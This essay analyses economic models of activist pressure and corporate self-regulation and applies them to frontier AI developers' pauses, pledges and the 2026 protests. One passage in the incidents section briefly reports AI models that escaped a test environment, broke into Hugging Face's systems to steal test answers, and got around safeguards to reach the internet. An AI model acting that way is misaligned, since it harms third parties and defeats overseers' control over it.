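Adcom received favourable treatment from both activists. PrivacyPlus participants chose between randomly generated offers that were equally good on average, and 69 percent chose Adcom. Even when Adcom's offer was more than $10 below Tracker's, 53 percent chose it, so they were not simply giving it credit for the $10 it had already sacrificed. Stryker participants in a separate group could set a different budget for each campaign, and they spent about $12 against Adcom and about $21 against Tracker.

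This favouritism reduced what Adcom had to offer. When Baron, Neale and Rao combined the participants' choices in simulated games, Adcom offered about $39 on average and Tracker about $52, after allowing for campaigns on which Stryker spent nothing. Even counting its existing policy, Adcom would have sacrificed only $49 for privacy, less than Tracker. A firm with a good reputation can therefore end up doing less because that reputation protects it.

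Baron, Neale and Rao consider the favouritism consistent with King and McDonnell's study of boycotts. But that study seems to show the opposite, since it found that firms with a responsible image were more likely to become targets. The experiment may be a poor guide to activists who want publicity, because its participants earned nothing for attacking a famous company.

The results support the first form of the radical flank effect more than the second. Participants' views of how extreme Stryker was had no clear effect on which company PrivacyPlus chose or how much it contributed to Stryker's campaign. Participants earned only $1 to $1.50 and never played against each other directly, so experienced activists might behave differently. Baron, Neale and Rao describe the experiment as a way to measure such behaviour rather than a test of the theory.

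### When a radical message puts people off

A radical group that needs public support also has to persuade people. Espinosa and Treich (2020), in *Moderate vs. Radical NGOs*, report a laboratory experiment with 307 people, mostly students, at the University of Rennes in France. One group read a text asking them to eat less meat and avoid products from intensive farms. Another read a text asking them to stop eating animal products altogether, and a third read nothing. The two texts differed only in their titles and final paragraphs.

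Several days before the experiment, participants had rated their agreement with ten justifications for eating meat, and they rated them again during it. Agreement fell by 5.2 percentage points after the moderate text and 3.4 points after the radical one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants could then donate to an animal charity, sign petitions against intensive chicken farming and for vegetarian school meals, and subscribe to a newsletter about plant-based diets.

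Espinosa and Treich combined these actions into a score from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.52 without a text, 0.53 after the moderate text and 0.46 after the radical one. The radical text weakened people's justifications for eating meat but didn't make them do more for animals. Espinosa and Treich attribute this to *reactance*, resistance to being told what to do. They estimate that the radical text raised the score by 0.014 by changing beliefs but lowered it by 0.078 through reactance. For the moderate text, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

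The evidence for a backlash is fragile. The radical text did significantly worse than the moderate one, but its difference from reading nothing was significant only after adjusting for differences between the groups, such as how much meat people ate, and fell just short of significance after a further adjustment for generosity in an earlier game. The experiment also measured only immediate reactions, and repeated campaigns might have a different effect.

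If people who refuse to sign a petition would also refuse to join a boycott, a radical message could weaken the threat that gives the moderate its bargaining power. But no participant read both texts, so the experiment is evidence only about how well each message works alone. It didn't test for a radical flank effect, such as people becoming more receptive to a moderate after hearing from a radical.

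### Who pays for the threat

In Baron's model, the moderate benefits from the radical's campaign, so it has a reason to help pay for it. In the online experiment, Stryker, the radical, had only $10 to spend, and PrivacyPlus, the moderate, could contribute up to $20 more. The first $10 contributed would raise the threatened harm by $15, and companies' offers should rise by the same amount. The second $10 would raise both by only $7. A moderate that cared only about its own partner should therefore give $10, while one that also valued what the radical won should give $20, because the second $10 would bring another $7 from each company.

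Of the 161 participants who played PrivacyPlus, half gave $10, 32 percent gave nothing and 17 percent gave $20. Most said they cared about what both activists achieved, but only a quarter of those gave the full $20. Baron, Neale and Rao suggest that many had not noticed that the radical's threat helped them. The instructions deliberately omitted this.

In their general model, the radical has no fixed budget. A moderate that cares about both activists' results pays half the cost of the radical's campaign, and one that cares only about its own results pays less. If quadrupling the spending doubles the harm, the self-interested moderate pays a third. This subsidy still raises the threat by 50 percent, partly because it leads the radical to spend more of its own money.

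Free riding becomes a problem when there are several moderates. Suppose two of them work in different industries and the same radical threatens both industries. If giving the radical another $10 would improve each moderate's results by $7, the two would gain $14 together. But neither would pay the $10 alone, and each would prefer that the other pay it.

A donor who supports all the groups can solve this problem, because it benefits no matter which group wins the concession. The Tides Foundation, which distributes donations to activist groups, gave $97,000 to RAN in 2013 and more than $100,000 each to the Environmental Defense Fund and Greenpeace. These grants show that one donor may support both kinds of group, but not that it wanted RAN to frighten companies into working with the others. In his 2016 model, Baron finds that donors want to threaten as many firms as possible, which gives them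 a reason to fund radicals.

Supporting radicals directly is riskier for a moderate, because it may find it harder to present itself as a partner to companies that suspect it of financing attacks on them. PETA describes itself as a legal activist organisation, but critics have told Congress that it backed a periodical linked to the Animal Liberation Front, the movement to which the Animal Rights Militia belongs.

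Groups also compete for donors, which can lead them to take different positions. In *Moderate vs. Radical Discourse of NGOs*, Espinosa and Treich (2019) contrast Baron's explanation, that activists specialise in different kinds of firm, with their own suggestion that different messages appeal to different people. In the later paper, they add that a group may choose how radical to be in order to keep its members' donations. A message that puts off most of the public could therefore still help the group's finances, while some of the harm falls on moderates working for the same cause.

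## Firms that self-regulate on principle and firms that calculate

Adcom, the fictional company that both activists favoured in the online experiment, had a basic privacy policy before any activist approached it. A real company might adopt such a policy for any of the three reasons Baron distinguished in 2001: principle, profit from customers or staff who value it, or fear of an activist campaign.

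Outsiders often can't tell whether a firm self-regulates on principle or because it expects to profit. Suppose three furniture retailers all buy better wood, which adds $9 to the cost of a table. The first has customers who pay $10 more for a table made from it. The second expects to avoid a boycott that would cost it $12 a table. The third loses $9 a table and considers the money well spent. Asking the retailers about their motives wouldn't help much, since a calculating retailer has reason to claim principle in front of customers, and principled managers have reason to tell shareholders that the policy is profitable. A change in circumstances would reveal more. The first retailer would go back to cheap wood if customers would pay only $5 extra, and the second would go back if the activists disbanded, but the third would keep buying better wood in either case.

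Customers have a practical reason to care about motive, because they can't check where a table's wood came from and only the third retailer would keep buying better wood if nobody were watching. A reputation for principle can therefore partly replace an activist's inspections, so a calculating retailer would want that reputation too.

### Which firm the activist targets

In *A Positive Theory of Moral Management, Social Pressure, and Corporate Social Performance*, Baron (2009) models a market with a morally managed firm and a self-interested one. Some citizens get a *warm glow*, the satisfaction of doing their part regardless of what it achieves. They can get it by buying from a responsible firm, holding its shares, giving directly to a cause or donating to an activist. The activist picks one of the firms, makes a demand and threatens to harm it. The target can fight, but both sides have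 reason to settle.

Donors who feel a warm glow enjoy giving even if their own gift changes nothing. This eases the free-rider problem that shrank the activist's budget in Baron and Diermeier's model. It also means the same person may hold shares in a responsible company and pay an activist to attack it.

Baron finds that an activist is more likely to target a principled firm than a calculating one if citizens don't distinguish between conduct that a firm chose and conduct that an activist forced on it, because the principled firm gives in more easily. Suppose an activist wants one of two retailers to replant a forest, at a cost of $10 million. Customers who reward any good conduct would bring the retailer $4 million in extra profit. The principled retailer's managers would also give up $3 million of profit to see the forest replanted, while the calculating retailer's managers would give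 up nothing. Neither retailer will replant voluntarily, but the activist could move the principled one by threatening a loss of just over $3 million, compared with just over $6 million for the calculating one.

If customers rewarded only what a firm does freely, neither retailer would gain the $4 million by giving in. The principled one would also put $6 million of existing profit at risk, because customers who saw it give in might suspect that its earlier purchases of better wood were also made under pressure. The table shows how much harm the activist would have to threaten, in millions of dollars.

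| | Principled retailer | Calculating retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers reward any good conduct | 3 | 6 |
| Customers reward only freely chosen conduct | 13 | 10 |

The calculating retailer is now the easier target, but only because of the damage to the principled retailer's existing reputation. Without that damage, the activist would need to threaten only $7 million to move the principled retailer, which would still be the easier target. A principled firm may also be able to avoid the damage by settling in private. According to *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, PETA buys shares in restaurant chains partly to gain leverage in private talks.

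Baron also finds that more capable activists attract more donations, target self-interested firms and win larger changes, while less capable ones target morally managed firms. The first row of the table shows part of the reason. An activist who can threaten only $4 million has to target the principled retailer, but one who can threaten $8 million can choose its target.

### How a campaign can help the less responsible firm

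An activist who can choose which firm to target may do better against the calculating firm, even if that firm is harder to influence. The two firms in the lobbying example could make the same product for $40 a unit or, with a cleaner process, for $46. Only the principled firm now uses the cleaner process, and customers pay nothing extra for it. An activist can force one of the firms to spend another $3 a unit on cleaner production.

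| | Principled firm's profit | Calculating firm's profit | Total spent on cleaner production |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | $256 | $484 | $96 |
| Campaign against the principled firm | $196 | $529 | $126 |
| Campaign against the calculating firm | $289 | $400 | $162 |

The campaign against the principled firm costs that firm $60, and its rival gains $45. It also does less good than the campaign against the calculating firm, because some production moves to the firm that does nothing. If every dollar spent on cleaner production does equal good, the campaign against the calculating firm does more than twice as much. An activist who was certain to beat the principled firm should still prefer to target the calculating one if the chance of beating it was better than about 45 percent.

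If staying open also cost each firm $200, the principled firm would lose money by conceding. If it closed, its rival would have the market to itself and earn $900 before paying the $200, and no firm would use the cleaner process.

Activists who count only their target's concessions will miss some of this damage. The principled firm will notice it, and it gains $33 when activists campaign against its rival. It therefore has reason to welcome activists to the industry, as long as they target the rival.

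### Whether principle survives competition

Even without a campaign, the principled firm in the table earns only a little more than half as much as its rival. On one view, such firms can't last because they will lose customers and investors to less scrupulous competitors, and the remaining firms will act responsibly only when it is profitable.

In *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole distinguish three kinds of responsible conduct by firms. The first raises a firm's profit in the long run. The second is *delegated philanthropy*, in which the firm does good on behalf of customers, staff or investors who are willing to pay for it. The third reflects the values of managers and directors, who pay for it with shareholders' money. The argument from competition applies to the third kind.

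Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, reply that tougher competition need not change a firm's conduct. Suppose customers would pay $5 extra for a table made of the better wood, which costs $9 more, and the retailer's managers would give up $6 of profit per table to use it. If the retailer switches and raises its price by $5, it keeps the same customers and earns $4 less per table. That is less than the $6 the managers would give up, so they buy the better wood. This calculation does not depend on how many customers would leave for a competitor if the retailer charged too much.

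Tougher competition makes it easier to lose customers, but it also lowers the profit on each sale, so losing a customer costs less. The two effects cancel as long as the retailer can adjust its price, its managers care about harm in proportion to the amount sold, and each additional table costs the same to make. The result holds even for managers who care about the total damage done by the industry, who are the most likely to excuse themselves by saying that if they don't do it, someone else will.

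Defenders of the first view can still reply, with good reason, that if competition had already cut the retailer's profit to $3 a table, it would lose $1 on each table by using the better wood. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that very ethical firms may be unable to break even. They would shield such firms and not-for-profits from the fiercest competition where buyers themselves prefer the less ethical product, and they think this is better than weakening competition everywhere.

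Investors can also keep a principled firm in business. If investors want a return of 10 percent, a principled firm that earns $9 million a year is worth $90 million, and a firm that earns $10 million is worth $100 million. But if enough investors accept 9 percent for the satisfaction of owning the principled firm, it is worth $100 million too. Only people who chose to accept the lower profit then bear it. This requires enough such investors to hold all the shares.

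Self-regulating on principle may even be profitable. Martin (2019), in *Moral management in competitive markets*, observes that Baron's models of moral management pay little attention to competition for customers, and finds that a morally managed firm can discourage its rival from competing on responsibility. Suppose a range of responsibly made products costs a shop $3 million a year to offer and brings in $4 million, which two shops would split if both offered it. One shop alone would earn $1 million, but two would each lose $1 million. If one shop's managers will offer the range whatever happens, a calculating rival stays out, and the first shop earns the $1 million.

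Shareholders who care only about profit therefore have reason to hire principled managers. The range then reflects both the managers' principles and the shareholders' calculation. The gain to society is also smaller than it looks, because the rival might otherwise have offered the range itself. If both sets of shareholders hire principled managers, both shops lose money. Martin finds that when competition is intense enough, shareholders appoint managers who do more than is best for society.

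All this assumes that customers know what each firm does. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, suppose instead that customers know only how an industry behaves on average. They point out that Volkswagen's emissions scandal cast doubt on the whole car industry. In the furniture example, if there is only one retailer, switching to better wood still earns it $5 a table. If there are two, one retailer's switch improves the average only half as much and earns it $2.50. Adding the $6 that the wood is worth to its managers gives $8.50, which no longer covers the $9 cost.

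A retailer whose managers valued the wood at $9 or more would switch no matter how many competitors it had, as long as it could afford to. So when customers can't tell firms apart, competition reduces the responsible conduct that customers would pay for, but not the conduct that managers choose on principle. This is nearly the opposite of the view that responsible conduct survives only when it is profitable.

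### What labels and enforcement add to conscience

A label can restore the reward for behaving well by showing customers which firms do. *Morally Motivated Self-Regulation* (Baron 2010) studies what labelling and other organisations add when people already have moral reasons to act. People in its model care more about those socially and economically close to them, and their altruism depends on what others do in return.

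Suppose each firm in a town can pay $4 million towards each of four causes, and each payment brings $10 million of benefits. Managers value a dollar of benefit at 60 cents if it goes to their neighbours, 50 cents if it goes to people elsewhere in the country, 30 cents if it goes to villagers near a foreign forest, and 10 cents if it goes to workers in a distant factory. Managers who care unconditionally would pay for the first two causes, which are worth $6 million and $5 million to them. But if they contribute only when others do, and nobody can see who has paid, they may pay for nothing.

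A label that shows who has paid can lead the managers to support the first two causes but not the third, which is worth only $3 million to them even if everyone else contributes. Baron similarly finds that certification extends self-regulation, but no further than unconditional altruism would.

Enforcement can extend self-regulation further than conscience alone because it adds a penalty for refusing. A $1 million penalty would be enough for the third cause, and $3 million for the fourth. Baron finds that activist pressure also extends self-regulation, and that for-profit enforcers are more aggressive than nonprofit ones.

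On this account, activists make the most difference where the people who benefit are far from those who pay, as with labour conditions in foreign supply chains. A smaller threat is enough when managers already care a little. In the villagers' case, a penalty of $1 million would be enough, compared with $4 million if the managers had no concern for the villagers.

### Whether principled firms attract more pressure

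The evidence on which firms activists target mostly concerns firms' conduct or image, and very little of it isolates their motives. The firms with a responsible image in King and McDonnell's boycott study may have attracted activists because they were famous, rather than because they looked responsible. The heavier polluters in Lenox and Eesley's data could be calculating firms or principled ones in dirty industries.

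The online experiment comes closer, because neither fictional company was famous. The radical's milder campaigns against Adcom suggest that good conduct protects a firm when fame is not a factor. But the participants were responding to Adcom's privacy policy, not to evidence of a motive, and they had nothing to gain from choosing an easier target, because the experiment was set up so that either company would give in.

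Past cooperation doesn't guarantee protection from activist campaigns either. PETA stopped working with McDonald's because of a dispute over how suppliers slaughtered chickens, and launched a campaign called "McCruelty". It thought the company had fallen behind Burger King and Wendy's. PETA seems to have judged McDonald's against its competitors, so a firm can lose its protection even if its own practices haven't gotten worse.

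Baron, Maretno Harjoto and Hoje Jo tested a related theory on many firms between 1996 and 2004. According to Stanford GSB's *Social Pressures Affect Corporate Strategy and Performance*, the theory treats the demands of government and activists as a third market alongside those for products and capital. They found that firms under more social pressure behaved more responsibly but had lower market values. More valuable firms also behaved more responsibly, which could be because managers indulge their own values when they can afford to, or because successful firms have more reputation to protect.

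A better test would follow firms through a change of chief executive unrelated to activism, such as a death or a planned retirement. The firm's size, brand and industry would stay much the same while its managers' values changed. If Baron's 2009 model is right, a firm with a principled successor should attract weaker activists and stop attracting stronger ones.

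## What the models predict for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The campaign group PauseAI (2026) points out that the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have signed a public warning about the danger AI poses to humanity. Activists who campaign against one of these companies therefore start out agreeing with it, at least in public, that the danger is real. The two sides disagree mainly about who should slow down, and whether anyone can bear the consequences of doing so first.

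### A few developers with different customers

The number of firms depends on which developers are counted. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued five American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) to stop them from building new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI, graded nine companies in its July 2026 AI Safety Index, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France.

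The developers have different kinds of customers. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts businesses' share of Anthropic's revenue at roughly 80 percent, and InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts it at about 85 percent. The InterCapital piece describes OpenAI's revenue as coming mostly from consumers. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of the company's revenue over the first nine months of the year and that many customers could cut their spending at any time. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a boycott of their AI products alone would barely reduce their revenue.

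The lead among frontier AI developers changes quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi judges that Anthropic then fell behind in the third quarter and had the best model again with Claude Opus 5.5. Customers can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. These generally trail the best closed models, but a developer cannot recall the copies once it has released them.

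Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, but they also sell it computing power and resell its Claude models, and Amazon and Google have invested in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Someone who switches from Gemini to Claude is therefore still sending money to Google.

Anthropic professes the most concern for safety in its legal structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes the company as a public benefit corporation that must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. The institute's reviewers ranked Anthropic first, but gave it only a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

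### What the models' quantities mean here

The levels in the last column are judgments, since nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI developers.

| Quantity in the models | Counterpart at a frontier developer | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of harming the firm | Effort needed to turn subscribers, large customers, staff or investors against it | Lower for OpenAI's consumer brand, higher for Anthropic's business sales |
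| Cost of conceding | Expense of a test report, an outside evaluator or a delayed model | Small for a report, enormous for a long pause alone |
| Chance of conceding | Managers' stated concern and past conduct | Higher at Anthropic, lower at xAI |
| Availability of substitutes | Rival services and open-weight models | High |
| Regulator's readiness to act | US government's willingness to impose binding rules | Low in general, higher after a security scare |

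Activists can do a developer more damage by persuading a few large customers to leave than by persuading many subscribers to cancel. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter was $16.8 billion, and its five largest customers each paid it an average of about $1.7 billion over nine months. Losing one of them would cost Anthropic about as much revenue as losing nine million people who pay $20 a month. RAN used a similar strategy when it pressured Home Depot and Kinko's instead of the timber companies that supplied them. But Anthropic has not named its largest customers, so activists would first have to identify them.

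Activists can also put pressure on a developer through its staff. Anthropic's revenue over the previous year came to more than $6.6 million per employee, equivalent to 27,500 such subscriptions. A single resignation would cost it far less than that, but experienced researchers are hard to replace, and Baron and Diermeier counted disrupted recruitment among the harms an activist can threaten.

The cost of conceding depends on the demand. Publishing a test report costs a developer very little, but a long pause is expensive if customers pay by use and a rival releases a better model in the meantime. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

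In Egorov and Harstad's model, the regulator imposes a law only if it values the change at more than the cost of monitoring it. President Trump has rejected a slowdown and dismissed fears of an AI takeover as fiction, so the US government looks like a regulator that will not act on general safety. It has moved faster on security. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in summer 2026, and officials' concerns delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

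### Which developer activists should target

Under Baron and Diermeier's formula, Anthropic is a better target than OpenAI. Suppose Anthropic has a 0.8 chance of conceding and OpenAI a 0.5 chance. If the two were equally easy to hurt, a campaign against Anthropic would be worth four times as much to the activist. Anthropic's business customers make it harder to hurt, but with the other parameters set to 1, it remains the better target until harming it costs the activist sixteen times as much as harming OpenAI. At that point, the activist would rely mostly on praise, offering a reward of 0.5 and threatening a harm of only 0.125.

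Baron's 2009 model predicts the same choice if the activist is weak and the public gives a firm credit even for conduct that activists forced on it. AI safety groups are still small. PauseAI called its February 2026 march in London the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI, and just over 300 people attended.

Other models predict different targets. In Innes's model, an activist often boycotts the larger firm. This would suggest OpenAI, which has the largest consumer business and a product with close substitutes. In Chiroleu-Assouline and Lambert-Mogiliansky's model, the activist disrupts the least vulnerable and most harmful firm and spares the others in return for concessions. Based on the July grades, that firm would be xAI among the American developers.

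Activists have often targeted OpenAI. The February march began at its London office and went on to Google's and Meta's. On October 20, a national protest for a freeze on AI included a rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters (KQED, *'Freeze AI Now'*, 2026). QuitGPT also chose OpenAI for its boycott. These choices fit Innes's model better than Baron and Diermeier's, but they also fit the simpler explanation that activists choose OpenAI because ChatGPT is the best-known AI product. Office locations may matter too, since protesters in London or San Francisco need a company with an office there.

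PauseAI picked Google DeepMind in 2025 because it could ask Google to do something the company had already agreed to do, a reason that gets little emphasis in these models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had joined other companies in promising to test its models rigorously and be open about the results. It then released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model at the time, without a test report. Meeting a demand like PauseAI's costs a company little, and the demand easily wins public sympathy. In Baron and Diermeier's formula, halving the cost of conceding quadruples the value of a campaign.

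By the same reasoning, developers have an incentive to promise nothing, because activists who pursue broken promises put the most pressure on the companies that made them. Similarly, in Lyon and Maxwell's model, the punishment for selective disclosure leads some firms to disclose nothing. Activists can weaken this incentive by also pressing companies that never promised anything.

On November 9, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, police arrested five people who had blocked an employee entrance at its Manhattan offices. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the groups involved objected to the financial risks of the AI boom, not to the technology's safety. The timing resembles that of the campaigns around annual meetings that Fioretti and colleagues studied.

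### Pausing alone and pausing together

Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year if both keep training new models. If only one pauses, it loses customers to its rival and earns $4 billion, while the rival earns $14 billion. If both pause, each earns $9 billion. Each developer also values the safety gained from each pause at $3 billion, whichever developer pauses. The table shows each developer's profit plus the value it places on safety, in billions of dollars, with the first developer's total first.

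| | Second developer pauses | Second developer continues |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer pauses** | 15, 15 | 7, 17 |
| **First developer continues** | 17, 7 | 10, 10 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma. Both developers would prefer a joint pause to a race, but each does better by continuing, no matter what the other does. If they valued the safety from each pause at $5.5 billion, each would want to match the other's choice. A developer would pause alone only if it valued that safety at $6 billion or more, so even two companies that care a great deal about safety may each be unwilling to pause alone.

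In 2026, Stop the AI Race, a movement founded by the activist Michael Trazzi, asked each developer to commit to pausing if the others did. If that commitment were binding and outsiders could check it, both developers in the example would gain by signing, even at the original $3 billion, because either both would pause or neither would. Without outside checks, each would gain $2 billion by secretly continuing while the other paused.

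A company can easily accept the demand because it doesn't have to act until everyone else has accepted too, so acceptance is weak evidence of what the company would really do. Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, had already said that he would support a pause in principle. A conditional promise also takes effect only if every important rival agrees. If each of the five developers in the November lawsuit had an 80 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all five would agree 33 percent of the time. For the nine developers in the safety index, the figure is 13 percent. Real decisions would not be independent, and each signature would probably make the next one easier to get.

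In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause regardless of what competitors did. By July the institute's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The example predicts these retreats, but like Nestlé's broken concessions, they do not fit Egorov and Harstad's assumption that self-regulation is permanent.

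Anthropic has announced shorter pauses without an agreement. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He also said that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it to improve later models. thezvi had read the October prospectus as ruling out such steps unless the whole industry took them, so Anthropic did more on its own than he expected.

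Anthropic still did much less on its own than it wants a law to require. Amodei proposed that Congress require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic's own wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long. The six-week delay is also only partial, because smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

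Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent that day, although a broker also began recommending them and the company joined the MSCI stock indices. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September and says the pause hurt it competitively. Neither case shows how much a year-long pause would hurt a developer.

### Whether pressure produces a common standard

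Baron and Diermeier's model allows for a race between potential targets or a milder industry code. Fischer and Lyon's model allows for an industry standard alongside a stricter one set by an NGO.

The race has not happened. It requires an activist who can punish whichever developer does least, and a low grade from the Future of Life Institute carries no obvious penalty. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey was already influencing companies' internal discussions. He has a stake in the survey's success, but five of the nine companies answered it, up from little or no interest at first.

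Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, and three of the four received failing grades. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts instead that firms expected to do badly will disclose, because they lose little by revealing a bad result. But the reviewers relied mainly on public policies and company disclosures, so not answering may have lowered the companies' grades. Mistral also argues that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The index also differs from a label because it grades companies whether or not they want to take part.

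The White House accord of September 29, 2026 looks more like an industry code. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page document promising internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, independent outside auditors, and a board committee to act on the audits. They also agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called the pact "morally binding". None of the four measures requires a company to slow down, so the accord is much more lenient than the pause commitments that the institute's reviewers wanted to keep.

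The accord might still gain some force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments can come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign them. If a court used the accord to judge negligence, developers that had not signed it would have a reason to meet its terms. The White House was also considering turning the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

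Some developers now ask for more than the accord. On November 30 Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and requiring proof of safeguards before each new level. Lyon and Salant's model explains why a company that has already slowed down would want such rules, since a law would impose the same costs on its rivals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. His company sells the chips, so fewer new models would mean fewer orders.

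David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, has a less flattering explanation. He calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. Both explanations predict that Anthropic will support regulation, so we can't tell from its support which is right. The threshold Anthropic lobbies for would be better evidence. Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves the exact line to regulators. If Anthropic lobbied for a threshold low enough to cover small companies with weak models, Sacks's explanation would become more convincing.

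According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge because real capture takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas this debate is public. In Daubanes and Rochet's model, the danger is instead that the industry will persuade officials to approve too much. Everything-PR reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that favours deregulating AI. His donation supports a different approach from the one in his company's essay.

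Developers also face a legal obstacle that the forestry companies apparently did not. If competitors agree to produce less, a court may treat the agreement as a cartel. Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ* reports that users of the four chatbots have filed a class action alleging that the companies' understanding about slowing down breaks antitrust law. Amodei has acknowledged the risk and hopes for a government exemption. OpenAI's Sam Altman supports federal rules but sees no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. A law would remove much of the antitrust risk, so the companies have another reason to want it.

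To apply a common limit, laboratories would also need a common measure. OpenAI proposed a statistic for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate it differently, so their results are hard to compare.

### Campaigns, incidents, staff and governments

The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute is the clearest case of a specific demand on one developer. Google released the model in March 2025. About a month later it published a short "model card" describing some internal tests, and it later added references to "external testers" without naming them. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*, a campaigner's account and the source for these events, places both disclosures before the protest of June 30, so the protest cannot have caused them. Criticism from safety experts and questions from journalists had already put pressure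 on Google.

The protesters also wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and outside groups that tested each model. Anyone who credits the protest with a later improvement would have to show that Google met these demands and was not responding to governments or copying its rivals.

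Incidents explain the changes of 2026 better than activist pressure does. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI's September pause followed another incident, in which an internal model got around its safeguards to reach the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company's stated aim was to focus on safety and security. These incidents are enough to explain both the alarm and the pause, even without a boycott or protest.

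The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) carried 1,171 signatures from people at frontier AI companies. The signatories wrote that each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Nolan notes that they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it, so the letter looks more like an attempt by workers and managers to get help with the prisoners' dilemma than like workers pressing their managers.

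Other staff pressure was less comfortable for the companies. According to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Anthropic researcher who had warned about the threat to humanity resigned, and a week of public agreement among industry leaders followed in September. By late November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that the most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. When Amodei announced the delay, he confirmed part of that reporting and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

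Governments shaped the accord. The White House convened the companies and Trump signed alongside them, after a summer of security breaches and two weeks after the leading developers had called for a slower pace. Trump, who had rejected sweeping legislation, presented the accord as self-policing. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, voluntary limits prevent a law by reducing demand for one. Congress had passed no new law by early December, which fits the model, but it might not have passed one anyway because the president was opposed.

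Developers may also have changed their policies to preempt campaigns, which would be hard to detect. The November 30 announcement came less than three weeks after the lawsuit against the five developers, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market listing, and during the staff's complaints. We can't tell from the dates alone which of these led to it. On the evidence so far, I think incidents and staff explain most of what the developers changed, and activists have mainly contributed by keeping the demand for a pause in public view.

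### The case for pressing developers, and the objections

Until recently, AI safety advocates mostly worked behind the scenes, in government offices and inside AI companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes why some of them reconsidered this approach. Their successes with governments proved fragile. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI, and the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its AI law. Advocates also worried that safety researchers inside the companies made those companies look respectable while they built increasingly powerful models.

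Some activists therefore took their protest to the developers. Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a one-day protest would put no pressure on a company. He said that "coming every day" and "actually being annoying" work. The war of attrition model supports coming every day, because a target gives in only if it expects the activist to stay. PauseAI also argues that if companies can ignore small promises while the risks are still fairly low, nobody will be able to hold them to large ones later.

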